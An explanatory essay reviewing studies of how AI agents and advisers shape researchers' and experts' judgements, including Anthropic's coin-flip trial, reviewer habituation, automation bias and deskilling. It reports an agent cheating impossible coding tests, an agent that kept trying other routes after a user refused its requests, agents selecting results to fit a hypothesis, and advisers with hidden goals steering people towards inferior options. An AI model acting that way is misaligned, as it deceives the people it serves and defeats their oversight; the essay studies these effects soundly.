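The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents obtained nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. When similar models showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Each side's final choice then widened the gap. Reviewers could not have caught this from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and in a sample of 40, 31 were passed by most of the human reviewers.

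*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) also studied the immigration question, but used newer models and got a different result. The researchers ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, twenty times each. Telling the agents to believe that immigration reduces support for social policy changed their methods but did not detectably shift their average estimates or their conclusions. The researchers then told the agents to look for defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely moved, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. The number of Codex runs that declared it supported rose from three to five.

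The experiments differ in ways that might explain this. Miao and colleagues made every agent pick one result out of a hundred, which gave its belief an extra chance to influence the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that an agent ran. Both experiments give researchers reason to distrust a conclusion that an agent chose after seeing the results, but neither shows how often such a choice goes wrong when nobody gives the agent a belief or tells it what to find.

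An AI system's suggestion may rest on a belief that the researcher unintentionally supplied. The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 in which eleven AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did. Participants often called the flattering models objective. If a researcher mentions her hypothesis when she asks for an analysis, the system may repeat it in what looks like a second opinion.

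The easiest protection is a page, written before the agent starts, that states the sample, the measures, the statistical model and what result would count as support. All four matter. In a further test, Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, and similar gaps remained. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code reached its new verdicts mostly by leaving out a rule for what counts as support, rather than by loosening one.

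If the researcher has already seen the result, she can ask how unusual it is. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that a plausible way of analysing the data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses, which cost about $1.68 each. Of the human analyses of immigration, 13.5 percent fell among the most extreme 5 percent. The m-value depends on how fairly the agents cover the plausible analyses, which is a matter of judgement.

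Researchers do not need to hold back if they are only exploring and say so, or if all the defensible analyses agree. Agents can help check whether the analyses agree. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Codex tried about as many models per run as a human team, and Claude Code tried about three times as many.

### When approval has become routine

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code written by AI agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code by Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65 percent approved more and 35 percent approved less. The paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests that the rise is more likely due to habit than to reviewers learning that the agents were good.

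*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing can be tiring too. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

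A low override rate may mean that people have stopped checking, but a careful reviewer of a good agent would also reject very little. To interpret the rate, the team needs to know how often the agent is wrong. It can't learn that from the approvals, because someone who approves out of habit will approve bad suggestions too. Someone has to check a random sample of the suggestions independently.

A very short review is stronger evidence that a researcher is not checking the AI system's work. If she approves a 600-line change in twenty seconds, she has not read it, however good it is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in armed conflicts approved an AI system's targeting outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. These accounts are secondhand, but they illustrate the problem well because a person was present and could not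 have examined the output.

Asking the reviewer to try harder is unlikely to help for long. It takes less effort to stop requesting approval for trivial steps and use the time to review a random sample of steps, along with those that are hard to undo.

Routine approval is acceptable if the team has measured how rarely the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests that a team that can tolerate an error rate of q should see about 3/q clean audits before it stops reviewing that kind of task. If the true error rate were q, n independent audits would all come back clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when n is 3/q. A team that can tolerate a 2 percent error rate therefore needs about 150 clean audits.

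The audits need to cover the lines that would expose an error. In the paper's experiment on briefs for clients, the wrong figure was corrected in all 20 reviews that included a lookup of a line exposing it. The 16 errors that got through all came from reviews with no such lookup.

### When the task calls for an independent person

A journal asks for a second referee because she may notice what the first one missed. The benefit depends on the two making different mistakes. If each misses a fraction m of serious flaws, and r is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a flaw with probability

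m² + r · m · (1 − m)

Suppose each of two referees misses 20 percent of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4 percent. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, perhaps because both asked the same AI what to look for, both miss 12 percent. If both repeat the AI's verdict, they miss the same 20 percent, and the second referee adds nothing. This can happen even if the AI is a better referee than either of them.

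Replication has the same weakness. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the method choices behind pairs of statistical models. Two models run by Codex typically shared about 70 percent of their choices, while two run by human teams shared about 45 percent. Twenty Codex runs are therefore probably a weaker check than twenty human teams, although Claude Code's models were about as varied as the human ones. The damage can be harder to see in labelling. If people labelling test answers see the AI's proposed labels first and adopt them, and the company then grades the AI against those labels, the grade partly measures whether the AI agrees with itself. A safety evaluator who lets a model suggest which of its behaviours to examine may miss any that the model leaves out.

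A researcher can usually protect her independence by writing down her verdict before she sees the AI's. If she changes it afterwards, she should keep both versions so that an editor or a safety group can see what the AI contributed.

She can still use AI for checks that leave the judgement to her. Stevance reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted submissions containing over 100 invented citations. It is unclear whether the reviewers relied on AI, but a tool that looked up each reference could have flagged the false ones without influencing anyone's view of the science.

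### Algorithmic resignation

All these precautions depend on people following them when they are tired or running late. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes building the restraint into the AI system. Under this approach, called algorithmic resignation, an organisation withholds or limits AI help in set conditions and leaves the decision to people.

The conditions may concern the system, as when a case is unlike anything in its training data or its confidence is low. They may concern the user, since a junior doctor may gain more from assistance than a senior one. They may also follow from a general policy, as when a law firm allows ChatGPT for internal research but not for advising clients. The organisation can block the output or add friction, such as a warning about uncertainty or a reminder of its policy. Bhatt and Sargeant also suggest encouraging the use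 of AI in some cases. For example, a hospital could prompt doctors to look at an AI's suggestion, which may counteract overconfidence.

A research group could apply this to several of the six situations. A labelling program could hide the AI's label until the person has entered her own. The team's software could hide the agent's proposal until the leader has recorded which tests she would cut, so that she would not have to rely on her resolve on Friday.

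Rules based on the AI's confidence won't block an answer that is confidently wrong. Rules based on the task are more dependable here, because a company can tell that a suggestion concerns an AI's permissions, or that a job is peer review, without knowing whether the AI is right. The organisation also has to want the restriction. Bhatt and Sargeant acknowledge that managers, employees and owners may want different levels of AI use, and a company in a hurry can switch off its own block. They expect algorithmic resignation to save money, protect reputations and help with legal compliance, but their article is a short proposal that reports no trial of it.

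### Where holding back is wrong

If an agent suggests a different setting for a ten-minute trial run, the team should try it. The most it can lose is ten minutes, so by the checking rule even a short review would take more time than it saves. But the team should make sure that the step is easy to reverse. As *Can You Undo It?* notes, restoring an old copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work. And if the team tries forty settings and reports only the best score, luck may account for much of that score, even though each trial was harmless.

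Holding back is also wasteful when a trustworthy test can settle the question quickly. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey AI systems that do research and find that the clearest successes pair an AI that generates ideas with an automatic check. AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid answers. A proof assistant, which checks each step of a mathematical proof, can verify one that no member of the team could have found. Passing such a test gives the team an independent reason to follow the suggestion, so they can act on it right away.

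Many tests are weaker than this. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny questioned how it had identified some of them. The systems they surveyed are also hard for outsiders to check. Of the 24 that run, 83 percent have released code, but only 38 percent have released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. An agent may also pass a test without doing the work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a result in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time.

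In urgent cases, waiting can do more harm than a bad suggestion. Stevance studies stellar explosions that remain visible for only a few days to a few weeks. The ATLAS survey observes about a billion bright sources, and she would need a year to compare a single night's images by eye. If she checked everything herself, the explosions would fade before she found them. Following a bad suggestion may waste some telescope time, but the data from a missed explosion can never be recovered.

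*Builder, Defender, Breaker* measures urgency as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If the ratio is below one, people cannot approve each action, so they must either let the system act without that approval or not automate the task. They can make that choice in advance, when they have time to set limits on what the system may do. The leader's ratio is also below one, because planting the faults takes several days and she has until Friday, but management set that deadline and can move it.

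## Experiments on whether experts follow AI advice

Holding back from acting on an AI system's suggestions slows researchers down, and they would not need rules about it if they reliably rejected bad advice on their own. The team leader predicts that she will follow her agent's advice, but people can be wrong about how they will behave. Some experimenters have given people in her position a choice between two reasonable options and measured how often the AI's preference determined their choice. Because neither option is wrong, these experiments can show whether AI advice influences people, but not whether it leads them into mistakes. Other experimenters have tested that by giving people wrong advice on questions that have a right answer.

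### The coin-flip experiment

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the experiment closest to the leader's situation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* on 50 professional analysts who practise causal inference, which means using data to work out whether one thing causes another.

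The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative. It subsidised an optional advice service for member farms and wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Each analyst worked on the cooperative's data for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and delivered an estimate and a recommendation.

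Each analyst made four choices of method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the options. The analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in level or by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time at farms in the programme with the change at other farms. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all members or only the enrolled farms, and how to weight the data.

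For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would argue for. The agent received this leaning in hidden instructions, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the instructions also told the agent to stay honest, not to distort the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip determined the agent's leaning on the final recommendation.

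The analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice: 92 percent for the measure of productivity, 90 percent for the weighting, 82 percent for the method of comparison and 81 percent for which farms to cover.

An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it about half the time, because the coin was as likely to land on her preferred option as on the other. The agent's effect was therefore smaller than the 86 percent agreement rate. Analysts chose a given option about 86 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 percent of the time when it favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points. So at least about 72 percent of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

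Most of these choices look like deference, if the test is whether the person would have accepted a different suggestion just as readily. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that people who follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument have not given up their intellectual independence. That may be true of any one analyst. But if she would have found an argument for the other option just as convincing, the argument she heard did not help her choose between them. She may also have thought the options equally good and let the agent pick, which does no harm in a single analysis.

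Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they changed their choice in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 percent when it agreed. The agent's disagreement therefore probably caused most of the switching. In the other 40 percent of disagreements, the analysts kept their own choice, so at least some of them used their right to refuse.

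The coin made the agent agree with these analysts about half the time, so they would have ended up with its option in about (94 + 60)/2 = 77 percent of cases. The overall figure was 86 percent, which implies that analysts with no stated preference followed the agent even more often. Having a view in advance may have made people a little less likely to follow the agent. But the analysts who stated one may also have already been more stubborn, or may have known more about that particular choice.

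### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. They were not necessarily being dishonest. Someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will usually give a reason for the measure and may not think to add where she heard it.

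A reviewer who reads a sensible justification is likely to conclude that the analyst weighed the options, but the analyst may have heard a good case for only one of them. A comprehension audit would show that she understood the method, but not whether she had chosen it herself.

The analysts' own impressions were also a poor guide to the agent's influence. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it took the lead. According to Mediafax, analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others were.

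### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured the alternative. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference amounts to four or five people.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the agent had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. TecnoAndroid gives two p-values for the overall recommendation, which also includes proposals to prolong the programme. The value is 0.037 in a simple comparison and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusts for some of the analysts' characteristics. Both are one-sided, so they count only results in the direction the researchers predicted. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double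 them, to 0.074 and 0.138, both above 0.05. The trial therefore does not establish whether the agent's opinion on the recommendation changed what people recommended.

By this stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which may explain why the agent's opinion influenced them less. But the agent had already influenced how they made the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme from the agents' leanings alone, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common recommendation.

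Suppose yield per hectare rises 5 percent, while yield relative to costs rises 2 percent. If an analyst lets the agent choose the measure, the agent settles the outcome even though she applies the board's threshold herself. The leader of the test team could make the same mistake if she left the analysis to the agent and made only the final decision. Once the agent has chosen which releases to compare and what counts as a failure, an honest reading of the numbers may leave her only one reasonable answer.

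Herdağdelen and colleagues also measured how often analysts recommended a policy that their own estimate did not support, which is closer to a mistake. They estimated that the agent's leaning changed this rate by 23 percentage points, but the p-value was 0.110, so the effect may be due to chance.

### How far the result applies

The agents in the trial pushed harder than agents normally would because the researchers had strengthened their leanings to measure the effect, so the influence may be weaker in everyday work. The trial also covered only one task, in one profession, with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but KIberblick points out that they did so after the first 17 participants had started, which could have given them some room to adjust the plan to early results. The late registration is unlikely to explain a 72-point gap, but it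 is another reason not to rely on the borderline results for the recommendation.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst could follow the agent on all four choices without making a mistake. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that most research on overreliance assumes there is a right answer. On that assumption, people rely too much on a system when they accept its mistakes and too little when they reject its good advice. Neither description fits a choice between two sound methods. The agent also had to give way when the data clearly contradicted it, so the trial did not test what analysts do when an agent persists with a bad recommendation.

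Using the agent may even have improved the analysts' work. Six of the eleven analysts who did the task without AI made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. But the eleven had chosen to work without AI and had less experience on average, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the agent. Still, the trial does not show that the 50 should have refused the agent's help. They might have done better to make the four choices themselves and let the agent write the code.

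### When many teams share a leaning

An AI model's preference that makes little difference to one analysis can have a large effect when many teams use the same model. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that an AI's preferences could shape important policies and lines of research even though nobody chose those preferences.

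The trial's figures give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose 20 teams analyse the same farm data. If a separate coin flip decided which measure each team's agent favoured, the teams would tend to split about evenly. If all 20 teams used one model that leaned towards yield per hectare, about 17 would choose yield per hectare (0.86 × 20 = 17.2). If the model leaned the other way, only about three would.

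The teams' agreement mostly reflects which measure the model tends to suggest. A reader who believed the teams had decided independently would reasonably take it as evidence that analysts have good reasons to prefer yield per hectare, because twenty coin flips produce a split of 17 to 3 or wider only about once in 400 attempts.

Many of the teams would also make the same choices throughout the analysis. If the rates for the four choices apply independently, the probability that a team follows the model on all four is 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.81, or about 55 percent. About 11 of the 20 teams would then use the same combination of methods. There are 16 possible combinations, so if the teams chose at random, an average of 1.25 teams would use each one.

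These numbers assume that an ordinary model leans as strongly as the agents in the trial, which had instructions to do so. But agents do seem to have habits of their own. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents repeat the analysis in a well-known study of minimum wages by the economists Card and Krueger. The agents had to choose, among other things, how to measure employment, for example by counting all employees or only full-time ones. The paper reports that they picked a given option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most statistically significant result. If research teams simply followed agents with this habit, they would tend to report effects that look clearer than they are, and these errors would not cancel out as random ones do.

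Other evidence is more reassuring. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Serafin Grundl, who compared AI systems with human economists on the same causal-inference tasks. The two groups had similar median estimates, but the economists produced more extreme estimates. If the AI systems all leaned strongly the same way on most questions and the economists did not, the medians would probably have differed more.

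Even with the same median, a field that relied on agents might see fewer unusual estimates. That would be an improvement if the unusual estimates come from mistakes, but the field would lose useful results if they come from a sound method that few people would think of. The AI models that reviewed the work ranked the human researchers below all three AI systems, which suggests that the unusual estimates come from mistakes. This is weak evidence, because AI judges sometimes favour work that resembles their own.

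### What people do with wrong advice

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested whether AI advisers can move people towards options that are worse for them, in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. The inferior products included one that did not exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

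Participants rated options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and one had the same goal but also used established influence tactics. The two advisers with a hidden goal multiplied the odds that participants would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The share who preferred it rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones.

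Most participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 86.8 percent called one helpful and 78.9 percent the other, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser. Members of a research team may therefore say an agent is useful even if its suggestions are bad. However, the participants were not experts in the products they compared, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary AI systems have goals like these.

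Five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi come closer to testing whether people refrain, because the 3,132 participants could answer "I don't know" to any of the difficult questions they faced. Some received deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. According to TecnoAndroid, people who saw a suggestion were far less likely to say that they did not know. Accuracy dropped to about a third of what it was without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising them for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

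As expected, people who followed wrong advice gave more wrong answers. More worryingly, they also stopped saying "I don't know". A person who doesn't know the answer can easily admit it when she has nothing to say, but once she has been given a plausible answer, she has to find a reason to reject it. The leader is in much the same position after reading the agent's paragraph on redundancy.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer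 some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it more than half the time.

In the first experiment, participants with access to the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. People who used it also became more confident, even when it had misled them. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and told them how they were doing. This improved performance, but wrong advice still made people less accurate.

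The same figures support the case for deferring. An assistant that is right with probability p changes people's accuracy by 25p − 15(1 − p) points on average, which is a gain whenever p is above 37.5 percent. Current AI systems do far better than that on many questions, so people who surrender to them may answer more questions correctly than people who think for themselves. Experiments that make an AI wrong on purpose, whether half the time or always, can show how people respond to its mistakes, but not how much harm those mistakes do in practice, which depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious each mistake is.

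Giving people time to look things up does not necessarily help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and asked them to judge its answers. In the second study, participants did research online first and were then more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In the first study, people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but no better overall.

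The second study is relevant to how the leader should spend another week if management gives her one. If she searches the logs for signs that the file-access test is redundant, she will probably find some, since the agent based its proposal on a real pattern. She would then be more confident in the proposal without knowing more about its weak point. Planting faults in a small model is a better use of the week because the results could count against the proposal.

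### Whether expertise protects people

Most participants in the experiments with wrong advice were members of the public, but an early experiment with pilots suggests that professionals may not do any better. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put professional crews in a flight simulator and gave them contradictory signs of an engine fire during take-off. An electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft displayed an instruction to shut down the first engine. But the ordinary engine instruments indicated that this engine was recovering and that the second was more badly damaged.

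Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings of their conversations showed that the crews with the electronic checklist discussed less information before they acted. They were trained to interpret the instruments in front of them, but they seem to have stopped looking too early because of the recommendation. The crews had very little time, though, and a research team with a week to decide might look further.

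*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) compares experienced and inexperienced professionals more directly. In the study, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among the least experienced, about 25 percent among the moderately experienced, and about 46 percent even among the most experienced.

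Experts can also trust an AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists who took part. Access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode the tool when it was confident.

An expert who resists advice is therefore not necessarily good at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 suggestions are bad. A novice who accepts everything makes 10 mistakes. An expert who rejects 20 suggestions at random will, on average, reject two bad ones and 18 good ones. If rejecting a good suggestion counts as a mistake, she makes 26 mistakes, because she also accepts the other eight bad suggestions.

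*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of investment advice, compared 152 participants who rated their investing knowledge as beginner or intermediate with 88 who rated it as advanced or expert. The less experienced group felt more influenced by the AI, with an average rating of 5.14 against 4.29, and gained more confidence from the conversation. They also moved their rankings and their willingness to invest further towards the AI's advice, but these differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

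The study is better evidence that experienced investors feel less influenced by the AI than that they actually are less influenced. This difference matters because, in the Anthropic trial, the analysts who regarded the recommendation as their own had moved about as far as the rest. The experienced investors also gave the AI higher ratings for moral trust, so they don't seem to have been generally suspicious of it. However, the comparison was exploratory, and people who call themselves experts in investing may not be experts.

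凤凰网 reports that in the Anthropic trial, analysts with more research experience, more education, a higher opinion of their own expertise or less trust in AI were not reliably less influenced than the others. The trial had only 50 analysts, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Because all the analysts knew the field, the trial did not test how novices would behave.

The results for radiologists and analysts are compatible. A mammogram has a correct assessment, and a radiologist who has seen thousands of scans can sometimes tell that the AI's suggestion is wrong. An analyst with 20 years of experience knows more than a beginner about the two ways of measuring productivity, but she also knows that both are acceptable, so her expertise gives her no reason to reject the agent's suggestion. Seniority may offer little protection against an AI's influence when the choice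 is between acceptable methods.

The leader's question has a right answer, as the radiologist's does, but she has no evidence comparable to a scan. A more senior leader could not judge the proposal any better on Friday, though she might find it easier to ask management for more time.

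## What happens to judgement as use continues

An hour-long experiment can show that people follow bad advice, but a research team may work with the same agent for a year. Over that time, its members might learn where the agent goes wrong or, as many writers fear, become worse at noticing its mistakes. If those writers are right, the leader of the test team who accepts the agent's proposal without checking it risks a faulty release and will also find the next proposal harder to refuse.

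A researcher could lose the ability to refuse an AI system's proposals in three ways. She could become less attentive and skim a bad proposal that she would have rejected if she had read it properly. Her skill could fade, or a new colleague could never acquire it, so that even a careful reading wouldn't reveal the problem. Or the company could stop giving her enough time. After a year of good proposals, management might cut the time for review from three days to an hour.

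These problems need different remedies. An obvious failure may restore people's attention within minutes, but it won't teach them how to design a file-access test, and neither attention nor skill helps much if they have no time to review. Most studies can show only one of the three problems, and some show a decline without showing which problem caused it.

### Attention

It can be sensible to pay less attention to an AI that is usually right. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a better algorithm can lead to worse results. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 suggestions right and a wary reviewer catches half of the 20 bad ones, so ten get through. A new version gets 88 right, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only one of the 12 bad ones, so 11 get through. The team may still prefer the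 new version because the reviewer saves a lot of time, but it should not expect fewer mistakes.

The form of the advice may also matter. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), Spatola compared chatbots that gave people instructions for a task, answers to it, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that people grew more reliant over time on AI designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors.

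People can usually recognise an obvious error if they look at it, so this result suggests a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Spatola's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how much a research team should worry. If the result carries over to research, the leader would do better to ask the agent how to tell whether two tests overlap than to ask which test to drop.

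In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Many had done so on purpose. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task was unimportant, or when the AI had done well before. One participant had examined the work at first but later decided, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it."

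Others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another said that even a long conversation with an agent could be mindless if it consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. A manager who counted this person's messages would mistakenly think they were closely involved. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common such lapses are, but they suggest that people can stay busy with an agent without judging its work.

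Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that failed the automatic checks because of a visible defect, and one that passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

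Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence in 43 of the cases in which they failed to fix a silent defect, and in 34 of those they gave it four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

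A visible failure may have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but one of 11 when there was one correct solution in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than on those before it. But the pattern fits what the interviewees said about relaxing after the AI does well.

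Participants did better in the second round, after seeing the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, or 51 percent, up from 28 percent. Continued use therefore does not have to make people's judgement worse. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every participant saw the results and there was no comparison group. Research teams also seldom learn so quickly which of their approvals were mistakes.

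People with more experience with AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, but people who knew Python well were. Beginners fixed about 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, practice with agents seems to be a poor substitute for knowing the work, so it matters whether people keep learning the work once an AI does it for them.

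### Skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

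The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper reports a 17 percent difference, but its figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. Either way, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

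The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to find out why an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI made more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and learned how the package works by solving them on their own.

Access to AI did not always lead to a low score. Seven developers who asked the assistant only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, about the same as the people without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four others had it write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39 percent. The developers who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or verify their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest average score, 24 percent. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged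 86 percent.

A manager who saw only the finished programs might not be able to tell the last two people from the four who never asked for an explanation. But the groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to them. Those who asked good questions may already have been better learners, so the trial does not prove that people who delegate would learn more by asking about concepts.

The trial shows that AI can keep people from learning a skill, at least over an hour. It doesn't show that people lose skills they already have, or that the gap lasts, because everyone took the quiz straight after the tasks. The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they would not need it at work the next day. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant because agents require even less participation, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

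In the first of their early trial runs, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Participants in the second run got stricter warnings, and about 25 percent still used it. These were paid online workers with little at stake, and researchers may be more disciplined. But a team that plans to work without AI for a while, or agrees that everyone will write down their own view before consulting the agent, should not assume that everyone does so.

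The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from experienced doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres still did some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

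Before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. If the patients were similar, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per thousand.

But nobody assigned doctors at random to start using AI or to carry on without it, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the tool, so the doctors may have been more tired or seen healthier patients. The assisted examinations support this suspicion. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, a lower rate than before they had the tool. If nothing else had changed, one would expect the tool to raise the rate.

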